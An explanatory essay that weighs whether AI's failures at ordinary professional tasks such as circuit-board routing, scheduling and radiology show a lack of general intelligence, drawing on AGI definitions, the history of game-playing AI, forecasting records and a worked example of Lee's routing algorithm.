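# What failures on ordinary professional tasks show about how general AI is

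## What is the argument about ordinary tasks and general AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is very uneven in what it can do. Programs have beaten the best human players of chess and Go, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Over the same period, AI has failed at tasks that trained people do every week, such as planning the wiring of a circuit board or drawing up a staff schedule. Some forecasters see these failures as a sign that the famous successes were narrow, while others think they show which work machines will take over later than the rest.

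In October 2017, an engineer designing a small circuit board for a gaming gadget had to route it, which means choosing a path for each copper line, or trace, so that it joins the right pins and touches no other trace. Doing this by hand would take at least ten hours. A computer could already beat the best Go player on earth, the engineer wrote in *Adventures in Autorouting*, so "surely it can route a mess of traces better than idiot me".

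The engineer tried four existing programs for the job, called autorouters, on the same board. One finished in about an hour with every connection made and no design rule broken. Another left two gaps, which took five minutes to close by hand. A third left four connections unmade, most of them blocked on all sides, and the last ran all night and produced hundreds of rule violations. The engineer came away optimistic, expecting that a router able to teach itself, as Go programs had, would soon beat people on every board. Sceptics put the same question differently, asking why people still do this work at all if AI is as able as its victories suggest.

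### The sceptical argument

Call work that a trained person does routinely for pay, and that carries no prestige as a test of intelligence, an *ordinary professional task*. The argument then runs:

1. A system with general intelligence could do ordinary professional tasks.
2. AI fails at such tasks.
3. So AI lacks general intelligence, and its triumphs elsewhere are narrow.

The first premise has a respectable precedent in the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's 2005 proposal that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) lists this definition alongside about a dozen competing ones. The premises support only the part of the conclusion about general intelligence. To conclude also that "its triumphs are narrow", a sceptic needs to explain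 how AI could achieve them without general ability.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is good evidence of general ability in a person, but not necessarily in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A program may play equally well because its makers wrote rules for it or because it practiced on a scale no person could match, and then its skill doesn't show general ability. Chollet attributes much of the intelligence on display to the researchers who wrote the program.

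The argument has two different targets, and people often switch between them. One is the *specialised system*, a program built or trained for one kind of task, such as a Go engine or an autorouter. A Go engine takes a board position and returns a move. It cannot take a circuit as input, so it has never tried and failed to route one. Against a specialised system, then, the second premise is about researchers using the methods that won at Go, who have not produced a machine that does the ordinary job. The question is whether those methods carry over to that job.

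A *general-purpose model* is one trained model, usually a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it), that people apply to many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that can perform a variety of tasks from systems specialised for one function, but it counts models that predict the shapes of biological molecules as general-purpose, since researchers can adapt them to many uses. When a general-purpose model fails at a task, it has actually attempted that task. The same model can work on a theorem and then on a board design, and if it does well on the first and badly on the second, both results are about the same system. It is also harder for a sceptic to call such a model "narrow", because its makers trained it on data about nearly everything.

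In September 2026, after an AI result on the equations of fluid flow, the blogger Jay Kruer argued in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that models generalise well only within "a small neighborhood of the specific tasks they've been trained on", and that there are so many of these neighbourhoods that together they look like one large area of competence. Kruer's evidence from ordinary work is that software firms still hire weak programmers who would score far below the models on current tests.

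Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, made a related case on 22 November 2026, two days after the news of the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he stressed how much the mathematician had guided the model, and how much both had relied on proof-checking software and a library of formal mathematics that have no counterpart in business or biology. The episode reminded him of the computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He admired that feat too, but attributed it to "brute force" applied to a single purpose, and thought that little else had come of it. He also repeated a remark by the journalist Jeremy Kahn that solving the Riemann Hypothesis helps nobody negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. The comparison with Deep Blue treats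 a general-purpose model as a specialised system, at least for forecasting, and much of the dispute is about whether that is fair.

Others draw a conclusion about when general AI will arrive. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) wrote that there was "essentially no chance of artificial general intelligence" within seven years. Bouchard based this partly on forecasts about everyday work, such as driving, reading medical scans and writing code, that had not come true by that autumn. Earlier that year, Marcus had argued from failure on a simpler task in *a knockout blow for llms*, in Communications of the ACM. He noted that leading models could not reliably solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957, and judged their chances of reaching general intelligence remote.

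### What it is that fails

A model on its own turns an input into an output. Ordinary professional tasks take many steps, so researchers usually test an *agent*, a general-purpose model that works in steps, using tools and reacting to their results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. The model runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, list what a harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how it recovers from errors and when it may stop. For example, Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it, according to company documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

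This matters for the second premise. "AI cannot route a board" is shorthand for a claim about one model in one harness at one date, and Pan and colleagues point out that the harness can greatly affect measured performance. Nobody can check a sceptic's claim unless it specifies the model, the harness and the date.

Much of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers can give to one system after another and score by a known method. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because they are easy to rerun and the same for everyone. He also warns that developers who aim at one score tend to take shortcuts on whatever it doesn't measure.

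### The opposing reading

Suppose AI will one day be able to do every ordinary professional task. It will not become able to do them all at once, because tasks differ in how much has been written about them, how easily a computer can check an attempt, and how hard people have tried to automate them. Some task has to be last. The day before AI can do that task, a critic could still point to it and make the same sceptical argument. Both premises would be true, even though AI would be able to do every ordinary professional task the next day.

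People who read failures this way also object to how the examples are chosen. A critic can choose from thousands of occupations after seeing which ones machines do badly, and can pick another once a machine masters the first. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit decades ago, in a passage that Chollet quotes. Each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, she wrote, a chorus of critics answered that this was not thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, for the reason about chess given above. A failure on a given date also shows the level of ability at that time but not the trend, which a forecaster needs to predict next year's level.

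This unevenness is usually called "jaggedness", meaning that a system is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easier. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, reviewed Anthropic's newest model on 9 November 2026 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He called the model "almost" a general intelligence, while granting that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick sees these gaps as a feature of a general system, while Marcus sees such gaps as a reason not to call a system general.

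A bolder inference is that an AI able to solve a famous mathematical problem can also do ordinary jobs, as in the headline of Wolfgang Munchau's column (2026), *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*. Sceptics and those who think general AI is arriving unevenly can both reject this inference, since both accept that a system may prove a famous theorem and still fail at routine work. They disagree about how long those failures will last.

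The two camps are closer on that point than their tone suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test (his reaction to the proof appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Kruer, from the other side, grants that the leading companies have a recipe for teaching models almost any specific task with clearly defined levels of performance. They disagree about how much ordinary work fits that description. Kruer thinks that writing down exactly what counts as good work often costs more than doing the work.

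### Three meanings of generality

*Generality* is how wide a range of tasks one system can do at a stated level, including tasks nobody built or trained it for. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is the common name for AI with a great deal of generality, but people have never agreed on how much is enough. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond technical papers. Three meanings are now in use, and each has implications for whether a model that does most office work well but cannot route a dense circuit board counts as AGI.

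**Doing every task.** Surveys of experts have asked when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a definition cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). By this standard, the unrouted board shows that the model is not general, and the first premise of the sceptical argument is true by definition. But no human is general by this standard either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, who is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer. Most people who use the every-task meaning therefore restrict it to tasks that some human can do, or that somebody pays for.

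**Doing well on average.** In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) score AI on ten broad cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, all weighted equally. A total failure in one ability lowers the score by ten points out of a hundred. The unrouted board might not lower it, because the test covers the abilities of a well-educated adult and leaves out specialised economic know-how. Mollick uses a similar but looser definition, AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Under either definition, a general system may fail at some ordinary professional tasks, so the first premise is true only if "most" is added to it.

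How far strengths should make up for weaknesses is a choice, and Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned it into a dial. If a system has scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ on $n$ abilities, its overall score is the generalised mean

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where a lower $p$ gives weak scores more influence. Take an invented model that scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. At $p = 1$ the formula is the plain average, 82. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, 72, and at $p = -1$ the harmonic mean, 50. As $p$ falls without limit the result approaches the weakest score, 10, and the average has turned into something close to the every-task meaning. Fourati himself averages over the values of $p$ from −1 to 1. The model's abilities are the same all the way down; only the tolerance for a gap has changed.

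**Learning new tasks quickly.** Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Bouchard (2025) holds a similar view in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, writing that general intelligence is "not just a large set of skills learned inefficiently". By this definition, a failed first attempt at the board matters little compared with how much practice the model then needs. If the model routes well after a few worked examples, the failure doesn't count against its generality. If it routes well only after its developers have trained it on a million boards, its success is weak evidence of generality, and a sceptic may still call the skill narrow.

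Aguilera Briones used the main families of AGI definitions to assess the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, and one person did all the scoring. Definitions based on task performance could confirm the claim, but those based on human psychological testing or learning efficiency did not. Economic definitions left it undecided because they require evidence that AI can replace paid labour.

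## Did victories at games foretell the automation of ordinary work?

Sceptics often point out that people in ordinary jobs have kept them even as machines have repeatedly beaten champions. They are broadly right about the famous cases, but several programs took over routine paid work long before any machine could beat a champion at chess or Go.

| Year | Forecast or event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
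| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast a computer chess champion, and an important theorem found by computer, within ten years | Both took about forty years |
| 1965 | Simon expects machines to do any human work within twenty years | They could not do so by 1985 |
| 1979 | Douglas Hofstadter expects that only a generally intelligent program will beat everyone at chess | A program that could only play chess did it in 1997 |
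| 1980 | XCON, a rule-based program, starts work on computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation | The company relied on it through the 1980s |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion | IBM retired the machine |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson beats two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | IBM sold cancer-treatment software under the Watson name, then sold off much of its health business in 2022 |
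| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, 4–1 | Successors did specialised engineering jobs, such as compressing video |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton says people should stop training radiologists | The number of US radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years |
| 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranks 99.8% of ranked players of the video game StarCraft II | DeepMind announced no commercial product based on it |
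| 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix | It served 14 cities by September 2026 |

### What the forecasters expected

Simon, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, made the first forecast at a 1957 meeting of operations researchers, according to his email *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Simon, 1998). The forecast was bold for its time. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the chess program he wrote with Newell, a computer scientist, and Cliff Shaw needed more than an hour for each move.

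The forecast came with a short survey of what computers could already do, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One computer played checkers fairly well, and others could play basic chess. Another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. So a computer was doing some ordinary engineering work forty years before one beat the chess champion.

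Newell came to see how inflexible the early programs were, including the chess program. According to the memoir *Allen Newell* (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), he increasingly worked on the limitations that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind. Simon was more confident, writing in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do".

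Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made the opposite mistake about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he no longer believed chess required thought.

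Simon and Hofstadter both treated chess as a sample of thinking in general. So did *ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Kasparov's defeat. It attributed the long delay to researchers badly underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model, though Deep Blue's engineers ended up hardly trying to model it.

### Why the methods did not carry over

Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million chess positions a second. IBM's engineers built special chips for this and, with help from grandmasters, wrote a formula that scored each position by thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. Almost none of that work was useful outside chess.

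AlphaGo relied more on learning. DeepMind first trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, to imitate moves from strong human games. The program then played against itself and improved by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. A second network estimated the chance of winning from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to decide which lines of play to explore. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

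This way of learning depends on conditions that Go meets. The rules are fixed, so what the program learns today is still true tomorrow. They also specify exactly which position follows each move, so a computer can simulate the game without error. Every game ends with a clear winner, and losing does no harm, so the program can practise for as long as its owners will fund the computing. In a 2018 interview reposted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called board games "quite easy in some ways" because the step from one state to the next is so well specified, and the real world "much more tricky". In the same article, Hinton complained that the reward signals in reinforcement learning tend to be "wimpy".

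StarCraft was a step towards messier problems, because players see only part of the map, act in real time and choose among a huge number of possible moves. But the game itself was still a perfect simulator with a clear way to win, and DeepMind could give each version of AlphaStar up to 200 years' worth of play in two weeks.

Few jobs offer all of this. A doctor who chooses a cancer treatment may not learn for years whether it was the right one, and can never find out how the same patient would have done on another. Doctors can't practice on a million simulated patients either, because nobody has an accurate simulator of the human body. Some office tasks are more like games, and researchers have tried reinforcement learning on circuit routing and chip layout, where a computer can at least check whether a design follows the rules.

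Watson differed because it never needed a simulator. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each and pressed the buzzer only when its confidence score was high enough. But IBM did have a clear standard of success, because it had thousands of old *Jeopardy!* clues with known correct answers.

Cancer treatment had no such archive. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained one version of Watson partly on invented patients. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, shelved another version after spending $62 million. The University of Texas auditors who revealed that sum examined contracts and spending and took no position on whether the software worked, so this episode is weaker evidence about AI's ability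 than people who retell it usually assume.

### Radiology after 2016

Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do a better job than radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. Ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in July 2026, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that Hinton has since said he meant only the analysis of images.

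It failed as a forecast about employment. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 in May 2023. Employers had 7,469 openings posted in May 2026, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports projected growth of 26% or more over the next three decades.

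Headcount is a poor measure of demand here, though. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains that a 1997 law capped the trainee posts funded by the main government programs at 1996 levels, so the profession can't grow quickly even when hospitals want more radiologists. Pay, which might be the first thing to fall if AI were replacing radiologists, has risen. Their average income reached $520,000 in 2025, more than 48% above the 2015 level, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and the survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites puts it at $571,000. Some of the demand has nothing to do with AI, because Americans have also become older and better insured.

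Hinton's claim did better as a forecast about reading images. By early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had cleared about 1,400 devices that use AI, and three-quarters of them were for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine. Some of the radiology devices match or beat radiologists on test sets. But most check for only one thing in one kind of image, such as a broken rib in a chest scan, and a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

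Radiology models can lose as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy on scans from a hospital that did not supply their training data. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

An older case shows how much results in tests and in practice can differ. In the 1990s, trials suggested that software would help doctors find breast cancer on mammograms, and by 2010 it was reading about 74% of US mammograms alongside a doctor. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that had adopted the software, doctors ordered 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Today's models are far better, but Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) quotes Curtis Langlotz of Stanford as saying that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have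 to check every flag.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on tasks like supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A reader of Works in Progress objected that the total time included meals and that not every radiologist teaches, so a typical radiologist probably spends a larger share of their time reading scans.

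The law also protects radiologists' jobs. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly sampled ten AI radiology products and found none that a patient could legally use without a professional. The post concludes that radiology provides little evidence about occupations with weaker protection. A commenter replied that some of these rules may exist because the software isn't good enough yet, which would make them partly evidence about its ability.

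Regulators have begun to let software work alone on narrow parts of the job. The FDA has cleared IDx-DR to check for eye damage from diabetes without a doctor reading the image, but only in adults with no earlier diagnosis, and the software must reject photographs if the image quality is too poor. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in Europe, the company Vara won certification in September 2026 for software that files reports on normal breast screenings in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist. Where countries use it, the software takes over one routine part of the job and leaves the suspicious scans to people.

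### Driving

Forecasts about driving have been wrong in both directions. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google announced that its test cars, with a person ready to take over, had driven 140,000 miles. Later expectations were too optimistic. Elon Musk said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away, and in 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise.

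Waymo, a sister company of Google, kept going. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). A month earlier it had opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

The best figures come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That is 50% more than a year earlier, but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April.

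Waymo's cars still get help from remote staff, who assisted a stopped car about 4 times per 100 rides between July and September. Unlike human drivers, the cars are also limited to set areas, and Waymo kept them off freeways for more than two months in 2026. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in California, which is more a business problem than a sign of bad driving.

A sceptic who said in 2016 that AI could not do a taxi driver's job was right. Today the claim is false in much of San Francisco and Phoenix, though it still holds for most of the world's roads. As with the eye-screening software, companies first automated a part of the job within limits they could set, and they have been widening those limits.

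Neither occupation is a direct test of whether victories at games foretell the automation of ordinary work. Hinton based his forecast on progress in recognising images, and Google's engineers were working on self-driving cars seven years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Both cases are evidence about the wider question of how long it takes to get from an impressive demonstration to a system that can replace people.

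### Ordinary work that machines took over first

In the late 1970s Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in so many combinations that technicians had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote an *expert system*, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human experts, to do this work. XCON, originally called R1, added any parts missing from a customer's order and worked out where each part should go in the cabinets. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, and estimates of the savings ranged from $25 million to $40 million a year.

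This was skilled and unglamorous work, and a machine did it 17 years before Deep Blue's victory and 36 years before AlphaGo's. Computers could take over a technician's job in 1980 even though they played Go poorly. But XCON was as narrow as a chess program. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and engineers had to change roughly half of them every year to keep up with new products.

By 1998, neural networks developed at AT&T were reading several million bank cheques a day. Machines make 94% of the decisions about which posts to remove at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Works in Progress. Checking posts is routine paid work too, but sceptics and enthusiasts rarely mention it when they argue about general AI.

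### Two explanations: Moravec and Dreyfus

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known account of why some tasks are so much easier for machines than others. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this *Moravec's paradox*.

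Moravec explained this gap by evolution. Seeing and moving feel effortless to us because natural selection has worked on them for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is so recent that we are still bad at it, so it seems hard to us and a machine can overtake us. He expected robots to catch up as computers came to match the processing power of a human brain, which he thought would happen within a few decades.

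Moravec's paradox fits driving well and reading scans fairly well. It doesn't fit the two standard examples of the sceptical argument, routing a circuit board and making a staff schedule. Both are abstract puzzles that require none of a toddler's skills, and Moravec thought such puzzles would suit a computer. The paradox also owes some of its appeal to the cases people pick. They overlook the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

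The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the inference from early success to later success. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he described a pattern he saw in translation, game playing and other fields: a dramatic early result on simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. He later called the mistake the first step fallacy, following the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that you will reach the sky if you keep going. Calling the climb a first step assumes the point in dispute, that the same path leads all the way.

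This is a strong objection to Simon's reasoning in 1957, and to the view that Deep Blue was a step towards automated office work. It is weaker when people measure progress on the job itself. Waymo's cars already drive passengers around a city, so its growing number of rides is not a first step towards doing that job. The open question is how far the service can spread.

Forecasters also can't tell from Dreyfus's objection how far away the goal is. The objection removes a reason for optimism but isn't a reason for pessimism, although Dreyfus himself was a pessimist.

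### How much the record can prove

There are very few cases. Suppose that a famous victory at a game had a fixed probability $p$ of leading to the automation of some related occupation within ten years. The probability that $n$ independent victories would all fail to do so is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaGo and AlphaStar all count as failures, that is four in a row, which would happen one time in sixteen even if each victory had a one-half chance of leading to automation within ten years. But the same laboratory built AlphaGo and AlphaStar with related methods, and AlphaStar's ten years don't end until 2029. Without AlphaStar, the figure is one in eight. The record therefore counts against the idea that such victories reliably lead to automation, but it doesn't show whether they do so rarely or about half the time. Checkers, backgammon and poker could be added, but nobody has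 said in advance which occupation should be automated after each victory.

It is unclear whether AlphaGo belongs among the failures. AI companies now use reinforcement learning, which was also used to train AlphaGo, to train general-purpose models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Programming is paid work, so if this training counts as AlphaGo's method, the method reached paid work in less than ten years. AlphaGo still belongs among the failures if the training is instead a new invention that has only reinforcement learning in common with it.

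How people chose the cases also matters. Researchers picked games because games suit their methods, and IBM wanted an audience, so the victories come from tasks where machines had the best chance. Critics chose most of the occupations after they knew the outcomes. Radiology is a partial exception because an optimist named it in advance, but it is famous now because his forecast failed. Technology executives brought it up several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and a White House paper on AI and the economy also mentioned it, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

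The biggest difficulty is that nearly every system in the record was specialised. Engineers would have had to build a new simulator, find a new measure of success and train a new program to get from Go to cancer treatment, and the lack of those things explains much of the delay. Developers of a general-purpose model don't have to start from scratch for each occupation, although a shortage of clear measures of success still makes the model harder to train. Slow adoption, which held back even good software in radiology, could affect both kinds of system.

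Hofstadter thought that a program able to beat everyone at chess would also be able to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. General-purpose models have since shown the opposite pattern. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it could discuss poetry at length but often made illegal chess moves.

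## Why were circuit-board routing and scheduling hard for machines that had beaten Go champions?

Routing a circuit board looks a lot like Go. Both are puzzles on a flat surface with exact rules, and a program can practise either one without breaking anything. For these reasons, the engineer who tried four autorouters in 2017 expected self-taught programs to overtake people soon. In a comparison published in July 2026, the best self-taught router still lost to a free rule-based program on all but the smallest real boards. Scheduling looks even easier, because software has solved such puzzles for decades, but many people still make schedules by hand.

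### What a router has to do

A printed circuit board holds electronic components and wires them together. Each component touches the board at metal contacts called *pads*. A *net* is a set of pads that must be connected, such as all the pads that need power from the battery. The router draws copper traces that join the pads of each net without touching any other net. Traces on the same layer of copper cannot cross, so a trace that must cross another moves to a different layer through a *via*, a plated hole.

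The board must also obey *design rules*, such as clearance, the smallest gap allowed between the copper of two different nets. A single violation can stop a factory from making the board. KiCad, a free program for designing boards, runs 38 kinds of check.

Song, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PCBWORLD*, write the task as an optimisation problem. Among routings $s$ that connect every net, find the one that achieves

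$$\min_{s}\; \lambda_w\,\ell(s) + \lambda_v\,n_{\text{via}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_{\text{drv}}(s) = 0$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the total length of wire in millimetres, $n_{\text{via}}(s)$ is the number of vias and $n_{\text{drv}}(s)$ is the number of design rule violations. The user picks the weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_v$. Suppose one routing has 400 mm of wire and six vias, and another has 430 mm and two vias. With $\lambda_w = 0.002$ and $\lambda_v = 0.1$, the costs are 1.4 and 1.06, so the longer routing is better. If $\lambda_v$ falls to 0.01, the costs become 0.86 and 0.88, and the shorter one is better.

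A board design can use more wire to save vias, or more vias to save wire, but no saving in either makes up for a violation. A board with 99 good connections and one short circuit is useless until somebody fixes it. The main score in *PCBWORLD* is therefore the *clean-pass rate*, the share of boards on which every connection is made and no design rule is broken.

### Lee's algorithm, and why order matters

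Many routers descend from a method that C. Y. Lee published in 1961. It divides the board into square cells and connects two pads as follows:

1. Write 0 in the cell of the starting pad.
2. Write 1 in every free cell next to it, then 2 in every free cell next to a 1, and so on. Skip any cell that holds another net's copper.
3. Stop when the numbers reach the other pad.
4. Walk back from there, always stepping to a cell whose number is one lower, until you reach 0. These cells become the trace.
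5. Mark the trace as occupied, erase the numbers and start on the next pair of pads.

The numbers spread outward one step at a time, so they always reach the target by a shortest path. If they run out of room before reaching it, no path exists around the copper already on the board.

One example is a board with one layer, five columns and three rows. Net A has two pads in the middle row, and net B has one pad in the top row and one in the bottom row.

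```
.  .  B  .  .
A  .  .  A  .
.  .  B  .  .
```

Suppose the router connects A first, starting from its left pad. The ripple reaches the right pad in three steps, and the trace runs straight along the middle row.

```
1  2  B  .  .
0  1  2  3  .
1  2  B  .  .
```

For net B, the ripple starts at the top pad. It can't pass through A's trace, shown here as #, so it goes around the right-hand end and arrives in six steps, which completes the board.

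```
2  1  0  1  2
#  #  #  #  3
.  .  6  5  4
```

Now suppose the router connects B first. B's shortest path is two steps straight down, which fills the middle column from edge to edge. When the router then tries to connect A, the ripple covers six cells and can spread no further.

```
1  2  #  .  .
0  1  #  A  .
1  2  #  .  .
```

B's trace was the best possible one for B, but it made the board impossible to finish. A router that started with the shortest net, a common rule of thumb, would fail here. On a two-layer board, A could go down through a via, pass under B's trace and come back up through another via.

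Trying every order works for two nets, but ten nets can go in 3,628,800 orders, and the largest boards that Song and colleagues collected have hundreds of nets. Some boards can't be finished in any order if each net takes its shortest path. Each search can also be large, because a two-layer board 100 mm square has two million cells on a 0.1 mm grid.

The standard remedy is *rip-up and reroute*. When A has no path, the router removes B's trace, connects A and then finds B a new path. In the example this takes one repair. On a crowded board, B's new path may force the router to remove a third net's trace, then a fourth, and it can end up repeating the same changes. Some routers discourage this by increasing the penalty for using any cell that several nets need, which gradually moves nets with an alternative path to other cells. Others stop after a set number of passes.

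Lee's method guarantees a shortest path for one connection. But routing all the connections on a board together is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best routes quickly for every board.

### What the formula leaves out

A board can have short wires, few vias and no design-rule violations and still work badly. A rapidly changing current in one trace can disturb another that runs beside it for a long way, even if the gap between them is legal. Current also has to return to its source. At high frequencies it tends to return through the sheet of copper directly beneath the trace, and if a slot cuts through that sheet, the current has to go around it. The wider loop makes the board emit and pick up more interference. A hot component may also depend on nearby copper to cool it.

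Wire length can also be the wrong thing to measure. *The Metamorphosis of the PCB Router* (2025), a trade column from I-Connect007, points out that what matters for a fast signal is how long it takes to arrive, and asks why a designer should analyse length at all. A contributor to the electronics forum EEVblog asked whether a machine's layout would be more prone to faults than a person's, and whether it would be easier to "bodge", or patch by hand.

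Engineers can turn some of these concerns into extra rules, such as a wider gap around a sensitive net. But they have to think of each rule and enter it, and the software can't accept some of what they know. *Adventures in Autorouting* describes a 2017 test in which only the lights and the button had to stay where they were. The other parts could have moved, the lights could have turned to any angle, and each light could have used almost any pin on the chip. The tester had no way to tell the autorouter any of this. A person laying out the whole board can use those freedoms to avoid a difficult route, but the autorouter has to work with the positions, angles and pins already fixed, which is harder.

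### Why engineers distrusted autorouters

Early autorouters drew only horizontal and vertical lines on a coarse grid, used too many vias and wasted space. According to a history by Altium (2016), which sells board-design software, fixing the result often took longer than routing the board by hand. Finer grids would have helped, but they needed more memory and processing power than ordinary computers had. Software companies then introduced "shape-based" routers, which follow the outlines of the copper instead of a grid, and by the late 1990s routers could push existing traces aside to make room. Engineers still routed most real designs by hand.

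A later method, river routing, used far fewer vias and spread traces evenly across layers, but hardly anyone adopted it. Altium says this is because designers plan the routes in their heads while they place the components, and didn't want software to interrupt them halfway. The company was promoting its own new router and gives no measurements, so its judgment of older products is weak evidence. I-Connect007 also makes the complaint about setup, reporting that preparing an autorouter often takes longer than routing by hand and that the result depends on the skill of the person who configures it.

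The router that produced hundreds of violations in 2017 was a free program called Freerouting. When a reader ran it on the same board with different settings, it had no violations and only four missing connections within minutes. The first result therefore understated what the software could do.

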